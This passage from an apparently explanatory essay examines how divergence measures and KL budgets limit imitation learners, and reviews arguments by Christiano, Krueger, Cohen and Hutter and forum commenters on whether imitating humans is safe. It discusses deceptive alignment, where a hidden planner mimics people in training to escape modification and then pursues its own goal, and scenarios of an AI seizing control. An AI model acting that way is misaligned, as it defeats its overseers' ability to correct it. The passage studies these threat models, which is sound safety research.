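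Replacing KL with another measure doesn't solve the problem. With a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrators. A related method, *quantilization*, samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of what the reference policy would do. If that fraction is a tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the reference. But this cap is also only as good as the reference policy, because if a clone mistakenly gives an action a 4.9 percent chance, quantilization can raise it to 49 percent.

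The paper proposes using the conservative imitator as the reference. Since that imitator never overestimates the demonstrator's probabilities, the KL from any policy to the imitator is at least as large as the KL to the demonstrator. Any upper limit on the KL to the imitator therefore also holds for the demonstrator, as long as the true policy is among those kept. The agent sometimes has to stop and ask for help, and nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently at the scale of a language model.

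A KL constraint is weak even when the reference policy matches the demonstrators exactly. With a budget of 10 nats, an event that occurs in one in a million demonstrator runs could occur in 76 percent of the agent's runs. The constraint reliably rules out only actions the demonstrators would never take.

### A robot that copies only the failures

The limits so far assume that the learner can get close to its demonstrators. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a learner that can't. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over in the same way the person does.

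If slow stacking counts as a different behavior from fast stacking, the robot's best imitation under many natural measures is to fail every time. Reverse KL is log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks slowly. Forward KL is infinite for every policy available to the robot because none includes fast stacking. If we give the robot a tiny fixed chance of stacking fast, forward KL becomes finite and is lowest when the robot fails the rest of the time. Jensen–Shannon divergence is also lowest when the robot always fails, but total variation is the same whether it always fails or stacks slowly 95 percent of the time.

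It also doesn't help much if the person is occasionally slow. Suppose 1 percent of the person's attempts are slow successes and 5 percent are failures. Both directions of KL then favor a robot that keeps this ratio, so it still fails five times out of six.

Choosing a different divergence therefore doesn't solve the problem, but the designer might solve it by changing what is compared. If the designer records only whether the blocks end up stacked, a slow robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time matches the demonstrators perfectly. To choose this measure, the designer has to know that success matters and speed doesn't.

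In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes to remedy this by changing the demonstrations. He extends adversarial training to three players. Hugh, the human, must always complete the task but otherwise tries to look like Arthur, the AI system, while Arthur tries to look like Hugh. Eva, a second AI system, acts as the discriminator and tries to tell them apart. In the block example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, because stacking fast would let Eva identify him. Arthur could then copy a success instead of a failure.

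This works only for what Hugh and Arthur can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the method teaches Arthur no way of moving, even though each can move alone. Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgments well enough to adjust to them. The method needs demonstrators who cooperate during training, so it can't fix a dataset of videos that were already recorded. With a mixed pool, it would also matter who plays Hugh, because a demonstrator can complete the task recklessly.

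### Could an imitator learn to plan too well?

A learner may also match people's behavior closely but produce it differently. Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a flexible model trained to predict their decisions will probably learn something like their planning process, but not exactly. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a model could pursue goals its demonstrators never had, or use means they would never consider. Krueger is unsure how serious this is, and suggests that the errors may be harmless or that designers could restrict models to forms that don't plan.

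Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that the data would be evidence against an unlimited planner. No person has ever acted as if they would take over the world just to make sure they finished a task, so a model that planned this way would predict people badly. A model that planned like a human in most situations and without limits in a few would be needlessly complicated. If a small correction would turn the wrong planner into the right one, training should find that correction.

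This reply is convincing for a learner that has finished training on plenty of data. It is less convincing for a neural network partway through training, which might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning. In behavior cloning, this stage would do no direct harm, because the learner doesn't act until training is over. GAIL, DAgger and on-policy distillation run the learner during training, so a network at this stage would already be acting. The risk therefore depends mainly on whether training is on-policy, and less on the direction of the divergence.

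The direction of the divergence affects which mistakes the objective can penalize. Behavior cloning gives a perfect score to a planner that behaves normally in states the demonstrators visited, whatever it does elsewhere. Reverse KL between trajectories would also penalize unusual behavior in the states the planner reaches, but only if the planner showed that behavior during training.

### The case that imitation is safe

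Cohen and Hutter claim more broadly that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. They conclude that anyone who predicts the opposite needs a careful argument, and they rebut six such arguments, including Krueger's.

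Another of the six arguments is that a system able to predict people who plan must contain a planning routine, which might find that seizing control would help it reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. To predict someone organizing a factory, the system may work out which emails that person would send, but this step doesn't send them.

They discuss the argument from *deceptive alignment* at greatest length. In this argument, a hidden planner might imitate people during training so that training doesn't alter it, then pursue its own goal afterwards. They object first that nothing in an imitator's training gives the planner reason to believe that its world continues beyond the next update. Second, the planner would contribute only by approving the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant could do that equally well, so updates that improve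 the imitation should gradually remove the planner. They acknowledge that the second objection isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

These exchanges depend on what it means to imitate well, not on the choice between forward and reverse KL. An average divergence is a weak test of rare behavior. Suppose a system tries to seize control in one run out of a million, and people would do so in one out of a trillion. This difference adds only about 0.00001 nats to the reverse KL and 0.000001 to the forward KL, far too little for anyone to notice in training. A low loss is therefore not enough to support Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, which also depends on their arguments about how models generalize, specifically about which explanations of the data a learner will find.

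Commenting on an earlier version of Grilo (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected that people have failed to take control of humanity because they couldn't, which is no evidence that they wouldn't if they could. Barnett nevertheless agrees that imitation is probably safe, because he doubts it will give AI systems enough power to take control. Grilo replied that most people lose interest in taking risks for more wealth once they have enough, and that a good imitator would share this trait. We have no data on what a person with that much power would do, and a divergence measured on existing demonstrations can't provide any.

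Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, objected that some people do want mass death. Grilo answered that such people won't be the ones training the most powerful models. That is a good answer to worries about who chooses the demonstrators, but a very broad pool of demonstrators may also include people with such aims. An ideal clone that acts on those aims in one run out of ten million, and handles a billion runs a day, will act on them 100 times a day, though with no more skill than the people it copies.

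The choice of divergence matters here only if the learner can't represent the whole pool of demonstrators. In that case, reverse KL tends to drop a group this small, while forward KL penalizes dropping it. A ratio cap doesn't remove the group, because the group's behavior is already within the cap.

### Adding rewards to an imitator

Even if pure imitation is safe, developers may not rely on it alone. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay, agrees that systems that get their abilities from imitating people aren't ruthless by default. But it predicts that imitation won't produce discoveries far beyond the human data, and that developers will turn to methods that search for whatever achieves a goal. One commenter objected that a faithful imitator of people would also invent things, as people do. The author replied that language models can imitate someone before and after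 a month of study, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that carries over to new subjects.

*Foom & Doom 2*, an earlier essay by the same author, uses invented numbers to illustrate roughly how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. The model's chance of writing a correct proof is 10^(−50) before training, 0.1 percent after learning to predict human text, and 30 percent after two kinds of reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore raises the log-probability of a correct proof by 108 nats, and the later training raises it by 5.7. The essay concludes that later training mostly selects among behaviors already learned from people, and warns that this could change as developers use more reinforcement learning.

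However, a KL budget of 5.7 nats is enough for selection to turn something an imitator does in one run out of 300 into something it does in every run.
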